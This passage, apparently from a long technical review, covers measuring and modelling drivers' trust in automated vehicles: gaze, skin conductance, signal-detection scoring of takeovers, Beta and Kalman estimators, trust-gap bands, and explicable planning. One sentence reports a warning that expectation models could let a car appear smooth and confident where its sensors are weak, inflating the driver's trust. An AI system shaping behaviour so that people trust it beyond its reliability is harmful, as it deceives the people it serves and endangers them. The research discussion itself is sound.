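In 2016 Hergeth and colleagues tested this with 35 people who worked on a visual task while a simulated car drove itself. Those who reported more trust looked up less often. Walker and colleagues call the relationship strong but give no figure. If the correlation were −0.5, for example, stated trust would account for a quarter of the variation in how often drivers looked up. With 35 people, the true correlation could then plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7. A relationship like this would be strong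 enough to compare groups of drivers, but too weak to infer how much an individual driver trusts the car from how often she looks up.

Drivers who trust a car less also sometimes watch the road less, the opposite of what researchers expect. Walker, Steinke and colleagues describe two experiments in which some drivers saw information about how well the car was coping. In Kunze and colleagues' study, the informed drivers reported less trust when visibility was low, watched the road more and completed fewer other tasks. In Helldin and colleagues' study, the informed drivers also trusted the car less, but they spent less time looking at the road and took over faster when they had to. They may have watched the display instead, since it could show when they would need to take over. A researcher with only the gaze recordings from that study would have concluded that the informed drivers trusted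 the car more.

Engagement in other tasks is simpler to record, for example as the number of puzzles a driver solves while the car drives itself. This measure depends heavily on the task, because drivers who doubt the car still get drawn into an absorbing video, and confident drivers go back to looking out of the window if the video is dull. The experimenter also influences the result, because a participant who is handed a tablet may assume that looking away is safe. Watching the road doesn't prove that a driver is supervising the car, since her mind may be elsewhere.

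### Skin conductance and heart rate

Researchers like bodily measures because drivers can't easily fake them. To measure skin conductance, they pass a tiny current through the skin between electrodes on the hand. Arousal activates the sweat glands within a few seconds, which makes the skin conduct better. Hergeth and colleagues did not measure skin conductance, but Walker and others later did and related it to where drivers looked.

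However, arousal can change without a change in trust. A child close to the kerb raises it even in a driver who fully expects the car to stop, and a phone call, an argument with a passenger or the novelty of being driven by a machine may also raise it. Arousal falls on a long, empty motorway whether or not trust rises. Heat, movement and deep breaths also affect the recording.

Heart rate also rises with caffeine, mental effort and the physical work of grabbing the wheel. It can briefly slow when a person turns their attention to something, so the first sign of a hazard may lower it. Resting heart rate also varies widely between people. Both measures are most useful when the same driver meets the same scene more than once and only the car's behaviour changes, because a hazard in the scene, such as a child at the kerb, then affects every recording alike.

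### Takeovers as signal detection

A takeover that the driver starts herself is the most direct sign of whether she is relying on the car. When the car requests the takeover, her response shows how ready she is to take control rather than whether she trusted the car. But researchers can learn little from the number of unprompted takeovers until they know which ones were needed.

Suppose a driver meets 20 scenes in a simulator. In 10 of them the car is about to make a dangerous mistake, and in the other 10 it will drive safely. Driver A steps in for 6 of the dangerous scenes and 1 of the safe ones, which gives her a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. Driver B steps in for 4 dangerous scenes and 3 safe ones. Both took over 7 times, but A prevented two more dangerous mistakes and made two fewer unnecessary takeovers.

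Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two aspects of this performance. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a driver distinguishes dangerous scenes from safe ones:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For driver A, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. Her threshold, *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. A positive *c* means she tends to leave the car in charge, and a negative *c* means she tends to step in.

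| | Dangerous scenes: took over | Safe scenes: took over | Total takeovers | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Driver B | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Driver C | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 13 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Driver C takes over nearly twice as often as A because she is quicker to step in, but she distinguishes the scenes equally well. A and B have similar raw counts but may need different help. Better information about the car's weak spots might help B, whereas A needs to act sooner on what she already notices.

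A threshold still doesn't measure trust by itself, because it also depends on how bad the driver considers each kind of error. On the model's usual assumptions, A's threshold would be the best choice for a driver who expected half the scenes to be dangerous and thought a needless takeover 2.2 times as bad as a missed one. It would also be the best choice for a driver who thought both errors equally bad but expected only 31% of the scenes to be dangerous. The car makes a dangerous mistake in half the scenes, so the driver who expects 31% overtrusts it, while the one who expects half judges it accurately but has odd priorities. Their takeovers would look the same, so researchers would have to ask each driver how often she expected the car to fail.

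Ten scenes of each kind is also a small sample. A driver who steps in for 6 out of 10 dangerous scenes might have a long-run hit rate from 26% to 88%. At rates of 0 or 1, *z* has no finite value, so analysts commonly add half a takeover to each count and one scene to each total. In every dangerous scene, they should also set a deadline at the last moment when braking would still help, and count any later takeover as a miss.

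### Reliance without trust

Reliance can be a misleading measure of trust when workload is high, because a busy drone operator may leave the flying to the automation however much she trusts it. Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed, and found that trust in the tool fell as workload rose. If busy operators also rely on automation more, anyone who measures trust by reliance will wrongly conclude that trust has risen.

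Boredom can make an operator seem to trust the vehicle more or less than she does. On an empty motorway, a driver may take the wheel for something to do, which looks like distrust, or pick up her phone despite doubts about the car, which looks like trust. Reliance may also not reflect trust when the operator has no alternative. For example, a driverless taxi drives itself however little its remote assistant trusts it.

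People may also change their minds about a machine without changing how they use it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Researchers who measured only advice-taking would have missed the improvement.

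### Counting agreement with the machine

Much research on AI advice nevertheless measures trust by reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way, by counting how often people agree with the machine and follow it. In a typical experiment, they write, researchers vary how trustworthy the AI is and see whether reliance changes. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, an early study already defined trust calibration as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability.

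In the simulator example, every scene that a driver leaves to the car counts as agreement. Drivers A and B both agree with the car in 13 of the 20 scenes, so the agreement rate, like the takeover count, doesn't distinguish them. Comparing the agreement rate with the car's reliability doesn't solve the problem. The car can handle 10 of the 20 scenes, so a driver who leaves it in charge for any 10 scenes has an agreement rate equal to its reliability, 50%. She would count as perfectly calibrated even if those were the 10 scenes the car can't handle.

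Researchers can fix part of this by scoring each decision against what the scene required, as the hit and false alarm rates do. This measures appropriate reliance well, but to measure trust they still have to ask the operator. Scoring also requires a known right answer. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for such well-defined problems, and object mainly to its use for decisions whose goals and options are themselves unclear. A car heading for a stalled trailer should brake, but there may be no single right answer at the time to whether a driverless taxi should wait behind a delivery lorry or go round it. If a remote assistant approves 98% of the vehicle's proposals, the approval rate doesn't distinguish between careful checking of good proposals and approval without checking.

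### Measures for a simulator, a road trial and a fleet

A simulator allows the fullest set of measures because researchers decide when the car will fail. To test whether a new display helps drivers in low sun, they could first measure drivers' disposition to trust, then give the Jian scale before and after the drives, shuffling its statements and reporting two scores. After each scene, drivers would answer the situational scale, or one question if the scenes come quickly. The scenes should include dangerous and harmless glare to allow researchers to calculate hit and false alarm rates. Gaze recordings provide data between questions. Skin conductance is worth measuring only if each driver meets matching scenes with and without a failure. Dangerous scenes must also be much more common than on a real road to provide enough data, but drivers who notice this will be more watchful than in their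 everyday driving.

Researchers cannot stage dangerous failures on the road, and hits will be too rare there to calculate a rate. They can record gaze and unprompted takeovers on video, then ask the driver at the next safe stop why she took over, to distinguish distrust from boredom or a wish to go faster. The three-statement form suits those stops, with a longer questionnaire at the start and end. Trust took about five drives to settle in Beggiato and colleagues' study, so one drive per person is not enough. Walker and colleagues recommend measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met as well as distance, so the choice of route matters as much as its length. Heart rate and skin conductance are hardly worth recording where traffic, temperature and conversation all change at once.

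A fleet's operating company has logs of when and in which situations drivers engage the automation, and when they take over. Some cars also have cameras that monitor the driver, but if the car sounds an alarm whenever she looks away, her gaze will partly reflect her wish to avoid the alarm. The company should report all these data as reliance and also send a short questionnaire to a random sample of owners, asking about named situations such as exit slip roads. The sample has to include owners who have stopped using the system, because they may trust it least and they leave no takeovers in the logs. For remote assistants, the company can insert proposals it knows are wrong into simulated shifts and count how many of these the assistants reject, and how many sound ones.

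## Estimating trust during a drive and comparing it with reliability

To warn the commuter that she trusts it too much on the slip road, her car has to estimate her trust during the drive. She can't fill in a questionnaire there, so the software has to use things it can record, such as how the car has performed, whether she has left the automation on and where she is looking. Researchers build these estimators by collecting frequent trust ratings in an experiment and fitting a formula to them, so any bias in the ratings carries over into the estimates.

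### The Beta model

The simplest estimator is a running tally of the vehicle's successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number from 0 to 1 and represent it with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over that range whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Each success adds a fixed weight to α and each failure adds another fixed weight to β. The estimate of trust is the mean of the curve:

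trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose that a driver starts with α = 4 and β = 2, and that a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3. A success might be a junction that the car handles without help.

| | α | β | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After ten successes | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| After one failure | 14 | 5 | 0.74 |
| After 21 more successes | 35 | 5 | 0.88 |

The single failure erases about two-thirds of the trust gained from the ten successes, and regaining it takes 21 more successes. Guo and Yang found that failures had a larger weight than successes for most of the people they studied.

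The starting values determine how firmly the driver holds her first opinion. With 40 and 20 in place of 4 and 2, her trust would still start at 0.67, but an immediate failure would lower it to 0.63 instead of 0.44. A long record also makes trust less sensitive to a single failure. After 100 successes from the original start, one failure lowers trust from 0.98 to 0.95. The order of events does not affect the final figure, so a failure this morning counts as much as one last spring. This seems unrealistic for a driver who has just had a fright.

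Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people. Each person had steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. A detector with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90% helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started with the parameter values that suited the other 38 people and adjusted them whenever that person gave a rating. The root mean square error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had given them only the drones' performance record and left out data on the operator's behaviour.

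The model was tested on new people, but they had to supply some trust ratings themselves. Each gave a rating after each of the first ten trials and after every tenth trial from then on, for a total of 18 ratings before the last trial. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model also fit some people poorly. Four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did, and the trust of others rose and fell in ways that the tally did not predict.

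On the road, the bigger difficulty is deciding what to count. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant and that everyone knows at once whether it succeeded. The commuter's car got round Monday's bend because of the lorry, but the drive would still be counted as a success. That may be right for estimating her trust, since the drive reassured her, but it would be wrong for estimating what the car can do. *TIP* (2023) extends the model by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with measured amounts of success and failure. It also adds trust that one person passes on to another, as when a remote assistant hears from a colleague that a vehicle is bad at roadworks. Researchers have since used Beta estimates to adjust a robot's choices.

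### The Kalman filter

An engineer can also model trust as a hidden quantity that changes over time and affects behaviour. In this state-space approach, one equation sets the next value of trust to a fraction of the current value plus the effect of a recent event, such as a false alarm. A second equation relates trust to something measurable, such as the share of time the driver looks away from the road. A Kalman filter predicts trust from the first equation, then uses the second to correct that prediction with the measurement. It gives more weight to the prediction or the measurement, depending on which is less uncertain.

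For example, suppose the first equation predicts trust of 0.70, give or take 0.1, and the driver's gaze suggests 0.50, give or take 0.2. The gaze reading has four times the variance (the square of the uncertainty), so it gets a weight of one-fifth. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.66, with a slightly smaller uncertainty of 0.09.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues applied this filter to simulated Level 3 driving in 2021. According to *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), the filter's inputs were eye tracking, time spent using the automation, performance on a secondary task, and a record of the car's correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Once researchers have fitted a filter of this kind, they no longer need ratings, but they must have interpreted the behaviour correctly. Its estimates would have been wrong for the informed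 drivers in Helldin and colleagues' experiment, who trusted the car less but also looked at the road less.

People also differ in how they react to the same drive. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, showed people online recordings of a Level 2 car passing ten junctions, in sunshine or in fog with snow. At some junctions the car braked late and hard. Viewers pressed a key if they wanted to take over, and rated their trust after each junction. The researchers used the ratings to split 138 people into a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36, who started with less trust and lost it faster when the car braked badly. Estimating trust with a separate adapted Kalman filter for each group cut the average squared error by 31% compared with one filter for everybody. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style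 made little difference.

That 31% is probably more than a carmaker could expect with a new customer. Liu and colleagues assigned each person to a group using that person's trust throughout the drive, including its average level. With a new driver, a car would have to estimate the group from a few junctions, and the study did not test how accurate those estimates would be.

Some researchers still use Kalman filters to estimate trust. For example, *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving*, published by SAE, applies one to driving behaviour. Others have tried bodily signals, but *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) concludes that predictions based on these signals need to improve before carmakers can use them, and proposes adapting a group model to each driver.

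### Switched-linear, hybrid and set-based models

Three newer models address different weaknesses of the Kalman approach. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) allows trust to rise and fall at different speeds. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) adds perceived risk and mental workload, and predicts when the driver will switch the automation on or off. Jeevanandam and Jain's set-based estimator of August 2026 gives a range for trust instead of a single value.

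| Model | Inputs | People | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched-linear (Williams and colleagues) | The system's recent performance against its longer record | 51, supervising a simulated robot search | A second session with the same people | Models for groups had smaller worst errors than one model for everybody |
| Hybrid (Jeevanandam and Jain) | A starting rating, and whether the car is passing roadworks | 16, in a driving simulator | The second half of the same drive, for the 7 people whom the model fitted well | Over 80% accuracy in predicting reliance for 4 of the 7 |
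| Set-based (Jeevanandam and Jain) | Roadworks, occasional ratings, and whether the automation is on | 20, of whom they analysed 15 | The later part of the same drive | Range agreed with at least 75% of ratings for 11 people |

In all of these studies, the researchers predicted trust only for people whose data they had already used to fit the model. The results therefore describe how well a car might estimate a driver's trust when it already has data from that driver.

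An ordinary linear model responds equally strongly to good and bad performance. Williams and colleagues instead switch between two main equations, one for when the robots are finding survivors more slowly than their longer record would suggest and one for when they are doing at least as well. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused after 45 seconds without a report. The researchers called 59.2% of participants ambivalent because their trust rose and fell at similar speeds. Another 32.6% were pessimistic, losing trust faster than they gained it, and 8.2% were optimistic, gaining trust faster than they lost it. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49, although 51 took part.

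In the fitted model, a pessimist's trust covers half the distance to its new level in about 57 time steps when the robots do badly and about 230 when they do well, leaving aside the size of each change in performance. The model of optimists is based on only four people, although optimists are the most likely to keep trusting a vehicle after it starts to fail. The small groups also weaken the comparison of worst errors, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 49, whatever the model.

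In the hybrid model, trust, perceived risk and workload each have their own equation, and all three respond to roadworks. Each driver has her own threshold for each, and she uses the automation if her trust or workload is above its threshold or her perceived risk is below its threshold. A trust rating is hard to interpret without the driver's threshold. At a rating of 0.6, a driver with a trust threshold of 0.7 is close to using the automation, while a driver with a threshold of 0.3 would already be using it, with trust well above the level she needs.

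Jeevanandam and Jain asked drivers for ratings when the simulated car stopped at junctions. When fitted to a whole drive, the model met their standards for both ratings and reliance for only 7 of the 16 people. When they fitted it to the first half of the drive and predicted the second, its error stayed within their limit of 0.1 on all three ratings for only one of those seven. For one driver, accuracy in predicting reliance dropped from 91% to 41%. That driver's workload ratings had not changed in the first half, so the data could not show how roadworks affected them. For another driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half from seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving.

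The set-based estimator starts with a range around the driver's latest rating and widens it every second to allow for unmeasured influences. It then removes any values that don't fit what the driver is doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rating puts trust between 0.60 and 0.70, and a minute later the range has widened to between 0.54 and 0.76. If the driver has left the automation on, and has previously done so only when her trust was at least 0.65, the range shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.76. If no value fits, the model must be wrong about her, and the software refits it at her next rating. This is a useful safeguard, because a Kalman filter would keep producing estimates even when the model was wrong.

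A range can agree with every rating simply by being wide. One participant's estimates agreed with all the ratings while covering only 0.4% of the possible values on average, but another's covered 38% to achieve the same agreement. The agreement percentages also appear to be based on only about four ratings per person in the test period, so a single miss could lower a person's percentage by 25 points.

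The set-based estimator predicted reliance somewhat better than a particle filter, which tracks a thousand guesses about the driver. Jeevanandam and Jain scored both methods by how well they ranked moments when the automation was on above moments when it was off. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The set-based estimator averaged 0.82 at sixty seconds ahead and 0.74 at fifteen, while the particle filter averaged 0.76 and 0.72. Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, but both methods scored higher at sixty seconds. Scores also varied widely between drivers, so the estimator's advantage at sixty seconds needs to be confirmed in a larger group.

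Neither driving study could test whether a model detects overtrust, because the simulated automation could complete the whole route without an error, so no level of trust was too high. An estimator's low average error can also be misleading when trust hardly varies. Most trust ratings in *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset of trust and comfort ratings from automated drives, are high, so an estimator that always predicted "high" would do well but miss every moment when trust fell. A fairer test would compare the estimator with a constant guess at each driver's usual trust level, especially just after the car has made a mistake.

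### The gap and its tolerance band

Once the software has an estimate of trust, it can subtract an estimate of the vehicle's trustworthiness in the same situation:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

A tolerance band sets how large a difference between estimated trust and estimated reliability to ignore. With a band of 0.08, trust counts as calibrated when trust minus reliability is between −0.08 and +0.08, as overtrust when the difference is above that range, and as undertrust when it is below. For a car, the reliability estimate would come from reliability figures for each situation.

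*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a testbed for AI systems in general that calculates this gap between trust and trustworthiness during use. The researchers tried it with a chatbot that helped with hiring, financial and legal tasks. The testbed estimates trust mostly from whether the user accepts each answer and, to a lesser extent, from ratings. It updates its estimate of trustworthiness when a human observer, hidden from the user, records a flaw or an improvement. When the gap leaves a set band, the testbed displays a message and may change the chatbot's instructions. The band was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for legal work, where the researchers wanted the system to react soonest.

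Fifteen people completed 144 steps, and the gap was outside the band at 103 of them. Much of this came from the design. The researchers set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, its language model's score on a general knowledge test. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in "under-trust", even though participants' intention to trust the chatbot averaged 5.0 out of 7. The narrow legal band did not have the intended effect. The gap was outside it at 64% of steps, compared with 82% in finance, because the gaps happened to be smaller in the legal sessions.

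The gap also can't show which of the two estimates is wrong. In CRiDiT, "under-trust" triggers a message that users can rely on the system, which is bad advice if the estimate of trustworthiness is too high. A car that started from the average reliability of its whole model range could give the same bad advice to a driver who has good reason to be wary of a particular junction.

Estimated trust can also lag behind estimated trustworthiness. In one legal session, the observer recorded a flaw that lowered estimated trustworthiness to 0.49 while estimated trust stayed at 0.88, a gap of +0.38. One step later, after the user had seen the answer, estimated trust had fallen to 0.65. Ding and colleagues attribute the large gap to the order in which the system updates its figures, since the user could not have reacted to the answer before it appeared. In a car, the same delay would matter because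 the commuter is in danger from the moment the lorry pulls away until her trust adjusts.

### Scales, errors and averages

Subtracting one estimate from the other makes sense only if both are on the same scale. In the Beta model, trust eventually settles at a value that depends on the weights as well as on reliability. If *r* is the vehicle's reliability, a success weighs 1 and a failure weighs 3, that value is

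*r* / (*r* + 3(1 − *r*))

An operator's trust in a vehicle that succeeds 90% of the time therefore ends up at 0.75, and the gap stays at −0.15 however long she uses it. She may be underestimating the vehicle, or she may know its record and say 0.75 because failures matter more to her than successes. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that no one has independently shown that their two scales are comparable. Asking drivers how many of the next 100 bends the car would take safely would at least put their answers in the same units as reliability.

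Even with the same units, a fixed band suits cars poorly because serious failures are rare. A driver who believes her car fails at one junction in 10,000, when it fails at one in 1,000, underestimates the danger tenfold. Her trust is 0.9999 and the car's trustworthiness is 0.999, so the gap is 0.0009, well within all of CRiDiT's bands. Under a band of 0.06, even a driver who thinks the car never fails at a junction where it fails one time in 20 would count as calibrated. Comparing expected and actual failure rates as a ratio would reveal both errors.

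Errors in the two estimates also combine. Suppose the typical error is 0.072 for trust, as in Guo and Yang's test, and 0.05 for trustworthiness. If the errors are independent, the gap has a typical error of √(0.072² + 0.05²), or about 0.088. If they are also normally distributed, software with a band of 0.08 would wrongly flag a perfectly calibrated driver about 36% of the time. Widening the band to 0.17 would reduce this to about 5%, but the software would then miss most cases of moderate overtrust.

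Errors with a common cause are harder to notice. If glare blinds the car's camera but the car's confidence score stays high, the estimate of trustworthiness will be too high. A driver who has seen no warning may also trust the car too much. The gap between trust and estimated trustworthiness is then close to zero, so the software reports calibrated trust shortly before the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

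The average gap between trust and reliability can also be zero when trust is wrong in every situation. Suppose a car handles 49 of 50 junctions correctly in sunshine, then 35 of 50 in fog. Its driver knows roughly how often it succeeds overall but doesn't connect its success rate with the weather.

| | Sunshine | Fog | Whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's trustworthiness | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
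| Driver's trust | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gap | −0.14 | +0.14 | 0 |

With a tolerance band of 0.08, she undertrusts the car in sunshine and overtrusts it in fog, but the gaps cancel out over the whole drive, so her trust looks perfectly calibrated. Averaging the absolute gaps would give 0.14, from which we could tell that her trust is miscalibrated, but not whether to encourage or warn her.

The software therefore has to calculate a gap for each situation, which requires an estimate of trust that can differ between situations. A single Beta tally can't provide one. Separate tallies for fog and sunshine could, but in this example their estimates would be wrong. Starting from 4 and 2 with equal weights, they would put the driver's trust at 0.95 in sunshine and 0.70 in fog, close to the car's real performance, although she makes no such distinction. The software would then classify her trust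 as well calibrated, because it was built on the assumption that she judges the car separately in each kind of weather. Only evidence from the driver herself, such as a rating or a takeover in fog, can show whether she does.

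## Checking a planned action against what the operator expects

The commuter's car could estimate her trust correctly and still surprise her at the bend, because a trust estimate doesn't include what she expects the car to do there. She expected it to slow down, but it was about to accelerate. Designers can add a check that compares each planned action with the operator's expectations before the car carries it out. The check can either measure how much the car's plan differs from the one the operator has in mind, or score the plan against the reasons people would give for or against it, such as saving time or keeping clear of a cyclist.

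### Comparing two plans

Plan comparison comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which software finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The software needs a model of the vehicle that lists the available actions and, for each one, what must be true beforehand, what it changes and how much time or other resources it takes. The operator has her own mental model of the vehicle, which may differ from the software's. The commuter's car slows for vehicles ahead and otherwise returns to its set speed, but she expects it to slow for bends too. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues trace puzzling behaviour to such differences in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016).

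No planner can read the operator's mind, so it relies on an expectation model instead. From this and the vehicle's model it works out two plans, the one that is best for the vehicle and the one the operator probably expects, and calculates the plan distance between them. Kulkarni and colleagues use three measures of distance, each running from 0 for identical plans to 1 for plans with nothing in common. The simplest compares the sets of actions:

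action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

Another compares the links between actions, where one action creates the conditions for the next. The last compares the situation after each step.

A lane change shows why one measure isn't enough. Suppose a driver expects her car to indicate and then move across in three small steps, but the car plans to move across first and indicate afterwards. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0, even though the car would give other drivers no warning. The step-by-step distance is 0.75 if the designer describes each situation only by the car's position and whether its indicator is on, because the plans then differ completely after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth.

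Explicability is how close a plan is to one the operator expects. Researchers can measure it by showing people a plan and asking them to mark each action as expected or unexpected. The score is the share of actions they mark as expected, so one unexpected action at the end can lower a score that was high until then. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner therefore keeps searching after it finds a first solution, up to a cost limit.

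The expected plan may be slower or more expensive than the vehicle's own best plan, so the planner has to trade one against the other. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, choose the plan with the lowest value of

cost + weight × distance

Suppose plan A has a cost of 10 and is exactly what the operator expects, so its distance from the expected plan is 0. Plan B has a cost of only 6 but a distance of 3.

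| Weight | Plan A (expected) | Plan B (cheaper) | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | B |
| 4/3 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | A |

The vehicle chooses the expected plan once the weight exceeds 4/3, because the penalty for plan B's distance is then larger than the 4 units it saves. The weight sets how much extra cost the designer will accept to bring the plan one unit closer to what the operator expects.

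Neither term measures danger unless the designer includes it in the cost, so a planner of this kind also needs a separate safety limit.

### Changing the plan or correcting the operator

When the two plans differ, the car can bring its plan closer to the operator's expectations or try to change those expectations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats these as the two basic remedies. The commuter's car could slow before the bend, but only if it can detect the bend from a map or a camera. Or it could tell her, by voice or on a display, that the speed control doesn't respond to bends. The car would still accelerate, but she would know to brake.

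Planning researchers call the second remedy model reconciliation. The software lists the differences between the vehicle's model and the expectation model, then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the expectation model that would make the vehicle's plan the best one there too. It leaves out differences that don't affect the plan. For example, it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief the commuter may have about how her car finds the lane markings, which doesn't affect the car's speed in the bend.

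A planner can combine both remedies. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, minimise

number of corrections + α × extra cost

where the extra cost is the difference from the vehicle's cheapest plan. Here α multiplies the cost, whereas the weight in Zhang and colleagues' formula multiplies the distance, so raising α favours the cheaper plan. Suppose that plan B from the earlier example would need three corrections. Its total is then 3, and the total for plan A, which needs no corrections but costs 4 more, is 4α. The expected plan wins only while α is below 3/4, the reciprocal of 4/3.

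Chakraborti and colleagues tried this on a task that resembles remote assistance. A robot moves through a damaged building while a supervisor outside follows it on a map drawn before the damage. The route the supervisor expects is now blocked, so any plan the robot chooses needs some explanation. The robot can clear some rubble and take a less efficient route, which requires one correction to the map, or take a more efficient route through a collapsed wall, which requires three.

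In a mock version of the task, 27 people judged whether the robot's plans were the best available and could ask for explanations. The plans had these averages:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the person | None | 16 |

With these averages, the formula selects the lowest-cost plan when α is above 0.5, the compromise when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the expected plan when α is below that range. Meeting expectations in full nearly tripled the robot's cost, and people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, because people lost 5 points for an explanation and 20 for a wrong answer.

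The choice of remedy also depends on how much time the operator has. A remote assistant looking at a stationary taxi has time to read three corrections to a map, but a driver entering a bend doesn't. A carmaker would therefore have to correct the driver's expectations before the drive or have the car choose a plan closer to what she expects.

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that the same model of what a person thinks can be used to deceive them. For example, a carmaker could use such a model to make a car drive smoothly and confidently where its sensors work poorly. Because the driver would find every action expected, she would trust the car more even as it became less trustworthy.

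### How designers learn what operators expect

To build their expectation model, Kulkarni and colleagues asked twenty licensed drivers eight questions about how an automated car should behave, such as whether it should always indicate before changing lanes, and turned the majority answers into rules. The drivers also watched simulated plans and marked each action as expected or not, and the researchers trained software to predict these ratings from the plan distances. Ten people then judged plans for 13 new driving problems, and on all 13 they scored the planner's plans higher than the most efficient ones. The planner's plans were less efficient in seven of the problems.

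Zhang and colleagues trained software to predict how people would label each action, rather than using explicit rules. They tested it on a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks that looked identical, so an observer couldn't tell why the robot sometimes made extra moves to avoid lifting a heavy one. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot and could make sense of 97.3% of its actions when it took their expectations into account, compared with 77.8% when it minimised effort. They rated how easy the plans were to understand at 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10, respectively.

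In that experiment, the robot met people's expectations by lifting the heavy block, which did no harm. Meeting expectations would be dangerous when a car needs to brake for a vehicle its driver can't see, because the driver expects the car to keep going. When the car has better information than the operator, correcting the operator's expectations is safer. Neither study tested this, since participants judged whether actions made sense, not whether they were safe.

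One problem with expectation models is that the majority answers, taken together, may describe few real people. Kulkarni and colleagues dropped two questions on which the drivers split 11 to 9, including one about moving over for a parked emergency vehicle. On the other six, the majority ranged from 15 drivers to all 20. If each driver's answers were independent of one another, only about 34% of drivers would agree with the majority on all six. A car programmed with the majority answers would then be wrong on at least one question for about two drivers in three.

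Researchers can also make mistakes when turning drivers' answers into a model. One question asked whether a car at a four-way stop should wait until the junction is clear, to be extra safe, or go when its turn comes. The paper's table of answers lists 15 drivers as choosing to wait, but according to its text, the majority chose to go, and the researchers built the model to match the text. If the table is right, the model has the car go when most of the drivers expected it to wait.

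The wording of the questions matters too. They were about what the car *should* do, but an operator may believe that a car should slow for a bend while knowing that it will not. Software that learns from labels also makes errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated rover, its predictions of explicability were generally between 50% and 150% of the true value. Expectations change with experience as well. After Tuesday the commuter no longer expects her car to slow for that bend, so a model built from her answers on Monday would be out of date.

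### Scoring a plan against people's reasons

A car's plan can be checked against an expected plan only if there is one, and people often disagree about what a car should do. In one case, an earlier version of Tesla's FSD stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines, while a human driver overtook illegally. A driver in a hurry, the cyclist and the authority that painted the lines could each want something different. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have used this case to develop a check that doesn't require an expected plan.

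They start from meaningful human control, an idea that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. It has two conditions. The tracking condition requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, including their values, plans and intentions. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for what the system does can be traced to at least one person. The tracking condition covers more people than explicability does, because it includes the reasons of people other than the operator.

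Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, turned the tracking condition into a calculation. They gave each of three people one concern. The driver wants to save time, the cyclist wants to feel safe and comfortable, and the policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane. A score of 1 means that the person is fully satisfied. Once the car passes a limit, the score decays exponentially:

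- driver = e^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the number of seconds the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, once this exceeds 10
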